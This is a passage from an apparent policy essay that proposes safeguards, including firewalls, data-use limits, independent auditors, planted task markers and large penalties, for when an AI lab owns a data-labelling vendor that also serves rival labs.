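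Staff can also leave the vendor and join its owner. California, where Scale is based, generally doesn't let companies stop employees from moving to a competitor, so the owner would have to make the promise. Meta could agree not to assign people hired from Scale to work that overlaps with what they did for other labs. This could work for an engineer, but a vendor can't build a complete firewall once its founder takes a job like Wang's, running all of Meta's AI work.

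Managers with responsibilities on both sides pose a similar problem. In February 2021 a senior UnitedHealth executive wrote that firewalls should not stop Optum and the insurer from working together to "harness the capabilities of both organizations", ProPublica reported. Such cooperation can be innocent, but it pressures staff to share what they know. No one who works on the owner's models should sit on a feedback vendor's board. The owner's representatives could see total revenue and costs, but not customers' names, project descriptions or forecasts of which experts each lab will need. The vendor's managers should earn bonuses for the vendor's results and hold no shares in the owner.

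A vendor will be tempted to reuse guidelines and rubrics, because writing them takes experts' time. Change's contracts show how a loophole can arise, because they let Change use customers' data once it had removed identifying details. The government argued that this would allow Change to share the data with UnitedHealth's insurer, though Change's executives testified that they had never read the contracts that way. Removing a lab's name from a rubric would protect the lab very little, because the criteria would still reveal what it wants to keep secret.

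The contract should instead copy the Broadcom rule and allow the vendor to use each lab's material only for that lab. The restriction should cover RL environments, tests for choosing raters and any software the vendor trains on the lab's ratings. The vendor could still reuse general knowledge, such as the fact that raters make fewer mistakes with shorter instructions. For material that is neither clearly lab-specific nor clearly general, the vendor could record who wrote each guideline and which earlier documents they used, so that an auditor could trace copying.

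The auditor should be someone the rival labs accept and the owner can't dismiss. The auditor would need the vendor's access logs and staffing records, and permission to search the owner's training data. Labs could help by hiding markers in their tasks, such as the name of an invented chemical. If 1% of a lab's tasks contain a marker and the owner copies 500 at random, there is about a 99% chance that at least one copied task contains a marker. If the owner copies only 50, the chance is about 39%. Markers would not reveal whether someone had disclosed a rival's plans in conversation.

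Because an auditor will miss some leaks, the penalty has to be larger than what the owner could gain. If a leak is worth $50 million to the owner and the chance of discovery is 10%, only a penalty above $500 million would deter it. American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that far exceeds the likely loss, but a lab that stood to lose $1 billion could justify a penalty of this size. The owner would have to guarantee the payment, since a vendor might not be able to afford it.

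Five years of monitoring would be too short if the owner kept its stake, because labs would keep giving the vendor new secrets. The monitor should stay for as long as the vendor serves both its owner and its owner's rivals. These safeguards would be expensive, and labs that need only general raters would probably still choose an independent vendor. The safeguards make more sense for a vendor with specialists whom the other labs can't find elsewhere.
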